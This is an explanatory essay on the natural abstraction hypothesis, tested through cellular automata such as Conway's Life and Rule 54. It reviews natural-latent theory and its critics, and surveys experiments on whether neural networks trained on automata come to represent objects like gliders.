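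The observer's direction from an object also matters. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Wentworth for AXRP, asked about a house that beams *The Simpsons* in one direction and the residents' heart rates in another. Wentworth replied that each beam would have its own abstraction, confined to the region it reaches. A gun also emits its stream in a particular direction, and an observer standing to one side of the stream has no use for its timing.

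A patch of ash that contains only still lifes is the same after 100 steps, so its complete contents are a natural latent between the two times. The theorem holds, but it doesn't pick out any object because too much information persists. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents in processes that, unlike settled ash, scramble part of their state and conserve the rest. A gas, for example, conserves its energy while collisions scramble its particles.

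Dividing the ash in space is more useful. An observer who sees one clump of an aircraft carrier knows that other live cells must be nearby, because the clump is not stable on its own. A block is stable on its own, so seeing one is only weak evidence about whether a second block touches it. The carrier's clumps therefore share information that two touching blocks mostly do not. This agrees with how Life players count them, with the carrier as one object and the blocks as two. But an observer cannot tell from the three cells of one clump which larger object they belong to.

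When a glider is damaged in a collision with debris, a patch before the collision and a patch after it still share the natural latent if the debris is always in the same place and the glider always re-forms. They would also share it if the first glider were destroyed and its arrival always triggered a replacement. A natural latent tracks information, so it cannot be used to determine whether the glider after the collision is the same one as before.

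### Where the probabilities come from

Mediation and redundancy are both statements about probabilities, and a deterministic run has none. Filan asked Wentworth why anyone inside the universe would be uncertain if the initial conditions determine everything.

Wentworth answered that observers can measure only so precisely. Nobody can see whether a billiard ball is in one place or a nanometre to the side, and each collision roughly doubles the error, so after enough collisions the observer has no idea where the balls are. Filan objected that reversible laws never lose information. Wentworth replied that information is lost between the state of the world and what the observer perceives, because many states look the same. An observer is also far too small to encode the state of the rest of the universe, unless the rest has an extremely simple structure.

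This is a good answer for an observer made of atoms, and it would also work for a creature living inside a Life grid. But an observer outside the grid can read every cell exactly and run the rule forward, so their uncertainty has to come from somewhere else. ARC created it by allowing only two sensors, and in the patches above, hiding the rest of the grid creates it. Without some such restriction, the only natural latents are constants.

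When Richard Guy spotted the glider, he knew the rule and could see the whole grid, but he had not worked out what the grid would do next. This kind of ignorance differs from lacking a measurement. Standard probability theory cannot represent it, because the theory assumes that anyone who knows the rule and the starting state also knows everything that follows from them.

### Objections and replies

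In 2023, the AI safety researchers Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of Wentworth's programme, and Nate Soares of MIRI published a shorter one. Both were sympathetic to its aims. Soares had independently come to the same hope by considering a gas. After a long time, even a superintelligence could predict a particle's velocity only through a standard statistical distribution that depends on the average energy, unless it simulated every collision. It would therefore have to use something equivalent to energy. Soares hoped that concepts such as "window" might work similarly, but did not think Wentworth's mathematics showed this.

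Part of the disagreement was about infinity. The version of the theory that Soares examined required infinitely many variables. He could not find a form that worked for finitely many, and he pointed out that there are only finitely many windows. Chan, Lang and Jenner made a related point about the telephone theorem. Because it is about infinite distance, it leaves out things like the speed of a rotating gear, which matters a few feet away but not in another galaxy. It also leaves out gliders on a grid with scattered ash, since every glider eventually hits something. Wentworth accepted this criticism. The 2025 theorem largely addresses it, because it needs only two parts and includes explicit error terms.

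The choice of parts is a harder problem. Chan, Lang and Jenner imagine two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. The side is redundant information, since it can be learned from either particle. But a physicist could describe the same system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, which removes the redundancy. Wentworth replied that our universe strongly favours dividing things by location, because causes act locally, and that re-describing the contents of a single location changes nothing important. Jenner was not convinced, because physicists do use centres of mass.

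Wentworth's reply works better in Life than in physics. The rule determines which cells are neighbours, so even the observer who sees Dennett's grid with its cells shuffled could work out the correct layout. But the rule does not determine how large the patches should be or how far apart in space and time, and the result depends heavily on these choices. Patches 100 steps apart share a glider because whoever placed them already knew how fast gliders travel. With a delay of 50 steps, the glider would be only halfway there and the second patch would be empty.

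Chan, Lang and Jenner also object that the theory measures information without considering how hard it is to extract. Some mathematical functions are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob's latent were the result of applying such a function to Alice's, the two would be equivalent under the theorem, yet Alice could not in practice decode Bob's. In Life, Bob could use the whole starting grid as his latent. The grid determines whether a glider will cross, but Alice would have to run the rule to find out. This is a serious limitation for ontology identification. Wentworth agreed, and said that the encoding of abstractions had become the main focus of his work.

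Soares also criticized a theorem that Wentworth used to explain why simple summaries are so common. The theorem assumes that a small summary of the observations exists, which Soares considered close to assuming the conclusion. Wentworth conceded that this was a big gap. The 2025 theorem has a similar gap, since it establishes what follows if a natural latent exists, and Wentworth and Lorell are clear that one often does not. It also proves only that Bob's variables determine Alice's, which is weaker than proving that Bob will use Alice's concept. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that he might, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the correlation, which gives a mind with limited memory a reason to store it. Soares instead expected that any definition loose enough to include windows would admit a huge number of abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals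 would determine which ones it noticed.

Concepts shaped by human history seem to support Soares. Filan gave the example of whales, which some biblical texts apparently class as fish. Wentworth said that whales belong partly to both groups. Someone studying body shape would do well to group them with fish, while someone studying genes or metabolism would group them with mammals. Wentworth's answer is reasonable, but it makes the better category depend on what the observer wants to predict, as with the two coarse-grainings of Rule 140.

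People also often tell Wentworth that laws are human inventions. He replies that an alien who wants to predict people still has to track their laws, because so many people act on the same ones, and the alien cannot change the laws by thinking about people differently. Life players' convention for still lifes that divide into four parts but not two is similar. An alien would need it to predict what players write on LifeWiki, but not to predict how the grid changes.

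### The missing calculation

The lack of experiments worried Chan, Lang and Jenner most. Wentworth had announced the project in 2021 as a way to test the hypothesis, and almost two years later there had been no major test. He replied that he had run some simple checks on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. He said he was still working out the details of the theory, and that until those were right it would be hard to know whether an experiment was measuring the right thing.

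His 2022 update gives a similar picture. He had hoped to have efficient algorithms for calculating natural abstractions in simulated worlds by the middle of that year, but "that basically didn't happen". His and Andrade's attempts in Life had failed, although calculating "local" abstractions in an image-generating network worked quite well. Wentworth had not written up these experiments, so it is hard to tell what went wrong in Life. He acknowledged that theory advancing faster than practice can be a sign of "theory coming decoupled from reality", but thought the gap was still too small to worry about. He also reported a proof about the mathematical form of natural abstractions, but later told Chan, Lang and Jenner that the proof was wrong and that the claim had an 80% chance of being wrong too.

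Recent work is still mostly theoretical. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, a list of the field's researchers and publications, includes Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts and a framework by Scott Garrabrant and others for causality between levels of abstraction. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a calculation of natural latents in a cellular automaton.

One obstacle appears when we link every pair of contents that can occur together in the two patches. A redundant variable must have the same value at both ends of every link, so it must be constant across any linked group. If every glider in the first patch reached the second, and the second received gliders from nowhere else, "glider" in the first patch and "glider" in the second would form their own group. But random starts sometimes put debris in the way, which links a glider in the first patch to an empty second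 patch. One such link merges the glider group with the group containing the empty second patch. With enough variety in the starting grids, all the groups merge and the only exactly redundant variable is a constant.

The program therefore has to ignore some links. It must choose them by comparing how often each link occurs with how often its two ends occur, because gliders are rare too and dropping the rarest links could lose them. It would also need a lot of data, since two five-by-five patches have about 10¹⁵ possible pairs of contents. The program would have to repeat the calculation for other patch sizes, distances and delays until it found the ones that gliders connect.

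## Whether trained networks find the same objects as people

Researchers can inspect a neural network trained on runs of an automaton to see whether it represents the same objects that people see. The network starts with no concept of a glider, so if it learned to track gliders, that would support the natural abstraction hypothesis. But a network can also predict a run perfectly without tracking gliders, by applying the automaton's rule to each cell.

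### Networks that learn the rule

A very small network can compute Life's rule. In *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) built one by hand that computes a single step with 25 weights, or adjustable numbers. Stacking n copies computes n steps with 23n + 2 weights. They then trained networks of the same design from random weights, each on a million random grids. Three of the 64 one-step networks learned the rule exactly, and no network learned two or more steps. With three times the original number of filters, more than half learned one step. Two steps required four times the original number, and even 24 times was not enough for three or more steps.

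The networks could represent the solution, but training rarely found it. Flipping the sign of one starting weight in a network that had trained successfully made training fail about 20% of the time. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) also reports no success with minimal networks at three or more steps.

Neural networks no longer have difficulty learning a single step of the Game of Life. In *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics*, Ahmed and Davis (2026) gave each unit a polynomial response, which can rise and then fall as the number of live neighbours increases. All 128 of their training runs succeeded, according to *The Geometry of Logic* (2026). It also describes LifeGPT, a transformer (the type of network behind language models) that predicted the next state of 109 out of 110 new grids without an error.

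Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, set a harder task. They used all 262,144 rules that, like Life's, depend only on a cell's state and its number of live neighbours, and kept half of them out of training. The network is given eight frames of a run under an unfamiliar rule, on an eight-by-eight grid whose edges wrap around, and must predict all 512 cells of the next eight frames. A standard convolutional network got 96.3% of cells right but predicted every cell correctly in only 18.9% of runs. A small transformer did so in 25.8% of runs, and in 99.9% when Guo and Liu supplied each cell together with its neighbourhood from the previous frame.

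The smallest model to complete every run had 2,600 weights. For each cell, it finds an earlier cell in the same situation and copies what happened next. It treats a live cell in a glider exactly like a live cell in ash, so it is among the models least likely to represent gliders, even though it is one of the best predictors of Life-like rules.

### Why limited computation favours objects

Representing gliders is more useful to a model when it must predict far ahead with little computation. Suppose it must predict the state of a 100-by-100 grid 100 steps from now. Applying the rule at every step takes a million cell updates. If the grid contains only a glider, Dennett's shortcut takes just a division and an addition.

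The shortcut requires a longer program, which has to include what gliders look like and, on busier grids, what happens when they hit other objects. A model that can run a million updates doesn't need this information, but a model that can't must either learn it or make worse predictions.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turned this trade-off into a measurement. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, they take the program P* that minimises

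|P| + E[log₂ (1 / P(X))]

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and P(X) is the probability it assigns to the data X. The second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program. For the chosen program, the first term is the data's epiplexity, which measures structure, and the second is the data's time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random. Dennett's criterion also compares description lengths, but it has no time limit. Without one, the 18-bit Life rule would give a shorter description than a catalogue of objects for almost any busy grid.

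By this measure, an object belongs in the program only if describing it saves more bits than it adds. If describing a certain collision adds 200 bits to the program and saves half a bit each time the collision occurs, the description is worth adding once the data contain more than 400 such collisions. A model trained on random runs should therefore learn about gliders early, since they appear often, and might never learn about Gosper's gun.

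Finzi and colleagues also use epiplexity to define emergence, by comparing two observers, one with much less computing time than the other. A system shows emergence if the two need programs of about the same length for a single step, but the observer with less time needs a longer program for many steps, and the gap grows without limit as the grid gets larger. They expect Life to meet this definition because larger grids contain more kinds of pattern worth learning, but they have not proved it.

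The argument implies that tracking objects helps a model in some of the five test cases but not others. A lone glider is worth tracking, and empty space is not, because it stays empty. Copying the present grid predicts both the touching blocks and the aircraft carrier perfectly, so counting them differently doesn't improve a model's predictions until something hits them. The shortest description of a gun's stream may be one picture that repeats every thirty steps. For a damaged glider, the model needs to predict whether a glider will come out, but not whether it will be the same one.

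### Evidence from one-row automata

Finzi and colleagues tested the argument by training transformers on elementary automata. They could not search through all possible programs, so they estimated program length from the training process. The simplest estimate adds up how much worse the network's predictions were during training than at the end, which approximates the number of bits it absorbed. A stricter estimate adds up the differences between a student network and the teacher network that generates its training data.

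Each network received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The rows had already evolved for 1,000 steps, so most of the initial disorder had settled.

| Rule | Typical run | Unpredictable content | Structure learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Simple repetition | Little | Little |
| 30 | Apparently random | Almost everything | Almost none |
| 54 | Gliders on a patterned background | Some | A lot |

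Under Rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state, so after 48 steps the whole row has moved 48 cells to the right. This gives a shortcut for predicting the row that doesn't involve objects. Rule 30 is one of the 16 rules for which nobody has found a coarse-graining, and the networks found no shortcut for it either. In a separate experiment, transformers learned to predict Rule 30 eight steps ahead, so the difficulty was how far ahead the networks had to predict, not the rule itself.

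The result for Rule 54 fits the argument, which a second experiment tested more directly. One type of network predicted Rule 54's state 64 steps ahead in a single jump, while another wrote out every fourth row along the way. With little computation, the single jump gave the shorter total description, and epiplexity rose as the networks grew. Above a certain amount of computation, writing out the intermediate rows suddenly gave the shorter description, and epiplexity fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the smaller networks learned more about gliders and collisions as they grew, until the larger ones had enough computation to apply the rule repeatedly.

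The sharp fall is good evidence that an observer with less computing power can have more to learn. The evidence for gliders is indirect, because epiplexity measures how much structure there is, not what it represents. The choice of 64 steps creates another possible shortcut. If the row wraps around, as it does in the paper's sample code for elementary automata, a Rule 54 glider that hits nothing returns to its starting place after exactly 64 steps. The background repeats every four steps, so it also returns to its starting state. If no gliders collide, a network could then predict the later row by copying the starting row.

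When predicting only a few steps ahead, networks seem to apply the rule step by step. Burtsev (2024), in *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, found that predicting one, two, three and four steps ahead took at least two, four, seven and ten layers, respectively. Each layer performs one round of calculation, so this increase would be expected if the network had to work out every intermediate row. But tracking objects offers little advantage over only four steps.

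Guo and Liu's comparison of Life with billiards shows what a shortcut is worth. They used a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a prediction. It could refine all eight future frames together or finish each frame before starting the next. These are the percentages of runs it completed without an error:

| | All frames together | One frame at a time |
|---|---|---|
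| Billiards | 99.2% | 100% |
| Life | 42.2% | 99.9% |

Guo and Liu explain that a ball's later position follows directly from its current position and velocity, whereas Life has to pass through every intermediate state. A lone glider is as easy to extrapolate as a ball, but on an eight-by-eight grid it can't travel far before it meets something. The same comparison on a large, settled grid would better test whether networks use gliders as shortcuts.

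In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained a separate copy of GPT-2, an early language model, on each of many elementary rules. A model needs only the last row of a run to predict the next, but models trained on more complex runs paid more attention to the previous ten rows, with a correlation of 0.66. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models learned a more complicated solution than the rule. Following objects through time would be one such solution, but attention to earlier rows doesn't show that the models did this. The model trained on Rule 179, which alternates between two patterns, simply attended to every other row.

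They then froze most of each model and retrained the rest on visual puzzles and chess. Models trained on complex rules generally did better, except those trained on some of the most chaotic rules. But models trained to predict one step ahead did better than those trained to predict five, even though predicting five steps should reward shortcuts more. This result fits poorly with the argument from limited computation, although five steps may be too few for objects to matter.

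### How to look for a glider inside a network

A more direct test is to look inside the network for a variable that represents the glider. As a network processes a grid, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small model called a probe, usually a linear one, to read a property from these activations. To look for gliders, they would record activations for many runs, label each position by whether it contains a glider, train the probe on some of the runs and test it on the rest.

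If a probe could find gliders in a trained network's activations, that alone would be weak evidence that the network had learned to represent them. Gliders are visible in the grid, so a sufficiently powerful probe could also find them in the raw input or in the activations of an untrained network. Researchers would have to show that gliders are easier to decode from the trained network than from either of these. A probe trained on two of the glider's four phases should also recognise the other two.

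Even if a probe can detect a glider from a network's activations, the network might not use that information to make its prediction. To check, researchers can keep the input the same, remove the part of the activations that the probe reads as "glider here", and let the network finish its calculation. If the network was relying on that part, the glider should be missing from where it would have arrived in the predicted grid, and the rest of the grid should be unaffected.

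As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a test for gliders. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) comes closest, using linear probes on transformers that infer an automaton's rule from examples. One probe tests for the contents of the neighbourhood that determines a cell's next state. Unlike a glider, though, that neighbourhood is part of the rule.

Networks can represent units larger than a cell. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes probes on a transformer that worked on Sudoku's 81-cell grids. From the fourth layer onward, probes for larger substructures were almost perfect, and probes for single cells were slightly worse. This is encouraging, but Sudoku's rules are stated in terms of rows, columns and boxes, so the network did not have to discover them the way it would have to discover gliders.

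Another approach lets the network build its own coarse description. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) applied the NIS+ system to Life. NIS+ summarises three-by-three windows, combines the summaries over several steps, and searches for a description in which each state determines future states as fully as possible. The researchers first trained it on steps 100 to 120 of random runs. Its predictions became clearer when they added starting grids containing two gliders to the training data, even though the test grid had three.

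Success with three gliders suggests that NIS+ learned about individual gliders, not just pairs. But a network that applies the same calculation to every window would get this ability from its design. People also had to add the gliders to the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that NIS+ would have discovered them in random runs.

### Good predictions without the underlying model

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, point out that a probe may recover several descriptions of the world from the same activations, so it can't show which one the network relies on. They instead test how a trained network generalises from a few examples of a new task.

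The researchers first choose a set of states that the network is supposed to have learned, such as the possible positions in a board game. They give each state a random label, 0 or 1, retrain the network on a few labelled examples, and record its guesses for other inputs. They repeat this with many random labellings. If the network has organised its inputs by state, it should make the same guess for two inputs in the same state, but not consistently do so for inputs in different states.

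The main example in "What Has a Foundation Model Found?" is a transformer with 109 million weights, trained on ten million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. It predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, but did badly when retrained to predict the gravitational force on a planet. A program that searches for a formula to match a model's outputs found a different, meaningless law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems. The same program found Newton's law when applied to a model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

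They obtained similar results with the board game Othello. After training on records of games, the networks' preferred moves were legal about 90% of the time, but the networks generalised poorly when the labels depended on the board. These are the transformer's scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Training before the test | Same board, same guess | Different boards, different guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Othello games | 0.70 | 0.62 |
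| None | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The trained networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. The difference between those boards did not matter for the networks' original task of predicting a legal move.

A network trained to predict Life one step ahead could similarly merge any two grids that have the same next state, such as an empty grid and one with a single live cell. Training a network to predict far ahead would encourage it to merge grids that contain the same gliders but different debris that soon dies out. To test this with Vafa and colleagues' method, researchers could label grids by which way a glider is heading, retrain the network on examples of one phase, and check whether it also predicts the heading correctly for the other phases.

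The orbit experiment is about laws more than objects. The planets' coordinates were already separate numbers in the input, so the network never had to pick out a planet from its surroundings. Kepler's ellipses also predict orbits very accurately without using the concept of force. The network's failure therefore shows that prediction doesn't require Newton's concepts, but we still don't know from this experiment whether a network would find planets in a picture of the sky.

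### Models as judges of what looks alive

Trained models can also replace people in the search for new creatures. Chan chose most of the Lenia catalogue by eye. ASAL, which Kumar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, uses a vision-language model instead. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains how vision-language models such as CLIP convert both pictures and text into lists of numbers. A picture's numbers are close to those of a caption that describes it well.

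ASAL can search in three ways. A person can supply a phrase, and the program adjusts the automaton's parameters until its pictures match the phrase. The program can also look for runs that keep producing something new, or for a varied collection of simulations. It found previously unseen creatures in Lenia and in Boids, a simulation of flocking, and it found cellular automata that, like Life, are open-ended. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* extends ASAL by having a second model propose each new phrase.

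These discoveries are useful, but ASAL scores whole images. It can select a rule that produces creatures, but it doesn't locate or count them, or determine whether a damaged one has survived.

Leniabreeder relies less on human descriptions. Faldor and Cully (2024) describe it in *Toward Artificial Open-Ended Evolution within Lenia using Quality-Diversity*. The program keeps a collection of Lenia patterns, changes them at random, and selects for variety as well as performance. One version compares patterns by features that people chose, such as mass, speed and direction. The other uses AURORA, in which a network learns the descriptions from pictures of the patterns, as in the work that Morel and colleagues cited.

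Learned descriptions have to change as the search goes on, because early patterns are less varied than later ones. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) explains that AURORA repeatedly retrains its network. Each time, it empties the collection and adds the patterns back according to their new descriptions. Patterns that counted as near-duplicates early in the search can therefore count as different later.

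AURORA produced a much wider range of moving creatures than the version with hand-chosen features. Variety was greatest when the researchers also stopped rewarding a particular quality, such as speed. They measured variety partly by how much the pictures differed pixel by pixel, a crude measure because random noise would also score well.

People still decide what the network sees, even though *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) credits this approach with letting the system adapt "without human intervention". *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021), an earlier paper about AURORA in robotics, found that its performance depends on which sensor data each robot records. In Lenia, a network that sees only single pictures can learn about shape but may miss differences in how creatures move.

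### What agreement with people would show

CLIP learned from pictures with captions that people wrote. If it gives high scores to the same Lenia creatures that Chan favoured, the simplest explanation is that it learned what people think living things look like. A creature might score well because it resembles a photograph of a cell under a microscope, even if it falls apart when something hits it. Such agreement is therefore weak evidence that the categories are natural.

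AURORA's network depends less on human descriptions than CLIP does because it learns from pictures of Lenia patterns without captions. Researchers could use it to group the creatures in Chan's catalogue and check whether the groups resemble Chan's 18 families. A match would be more informative than agreement with CLIP, but it could reflect visual similarity alone. To show more than that, the families would also need to help predict something the network was not trained on, such as which creatures survive a collision.

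People also influence networks when they design them. Guo and Liu trained a transformer on Life. It completed 39.1% of runs when it read the grid as a single line of cells, and all of them when they encoded each cell's row and column instead. Encoding the row and column does not bias the network towards human concepts, because Life's rule determines which cells are neighbours. A design that divided the grid into glider-sized windows would be harder to defend.

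The fairest tests use objects that people do not easily see. A model trained on photographs would probably overlook Rule 54's gliders, as people do. Shalizi and colleagues' filter found them without using any human pictures, which is better evidence for natural categories than any result so far from a trained network.

Rule 54 would therefore be a good place to try the missing probe. Hanson and Crutchfield's filter can label every particle automatically, which gives the probe precise targets. Finzi and colleagues' experiment already provides networks with different amounts of computation. If their interpretation is right, gliders should be easy to decode from the activations of networks that predict many steps in one jump, and removing them from those activations should make the predictions worse. The same edit should matter much less in networks that have enough computation to work through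 the intermediate rows.
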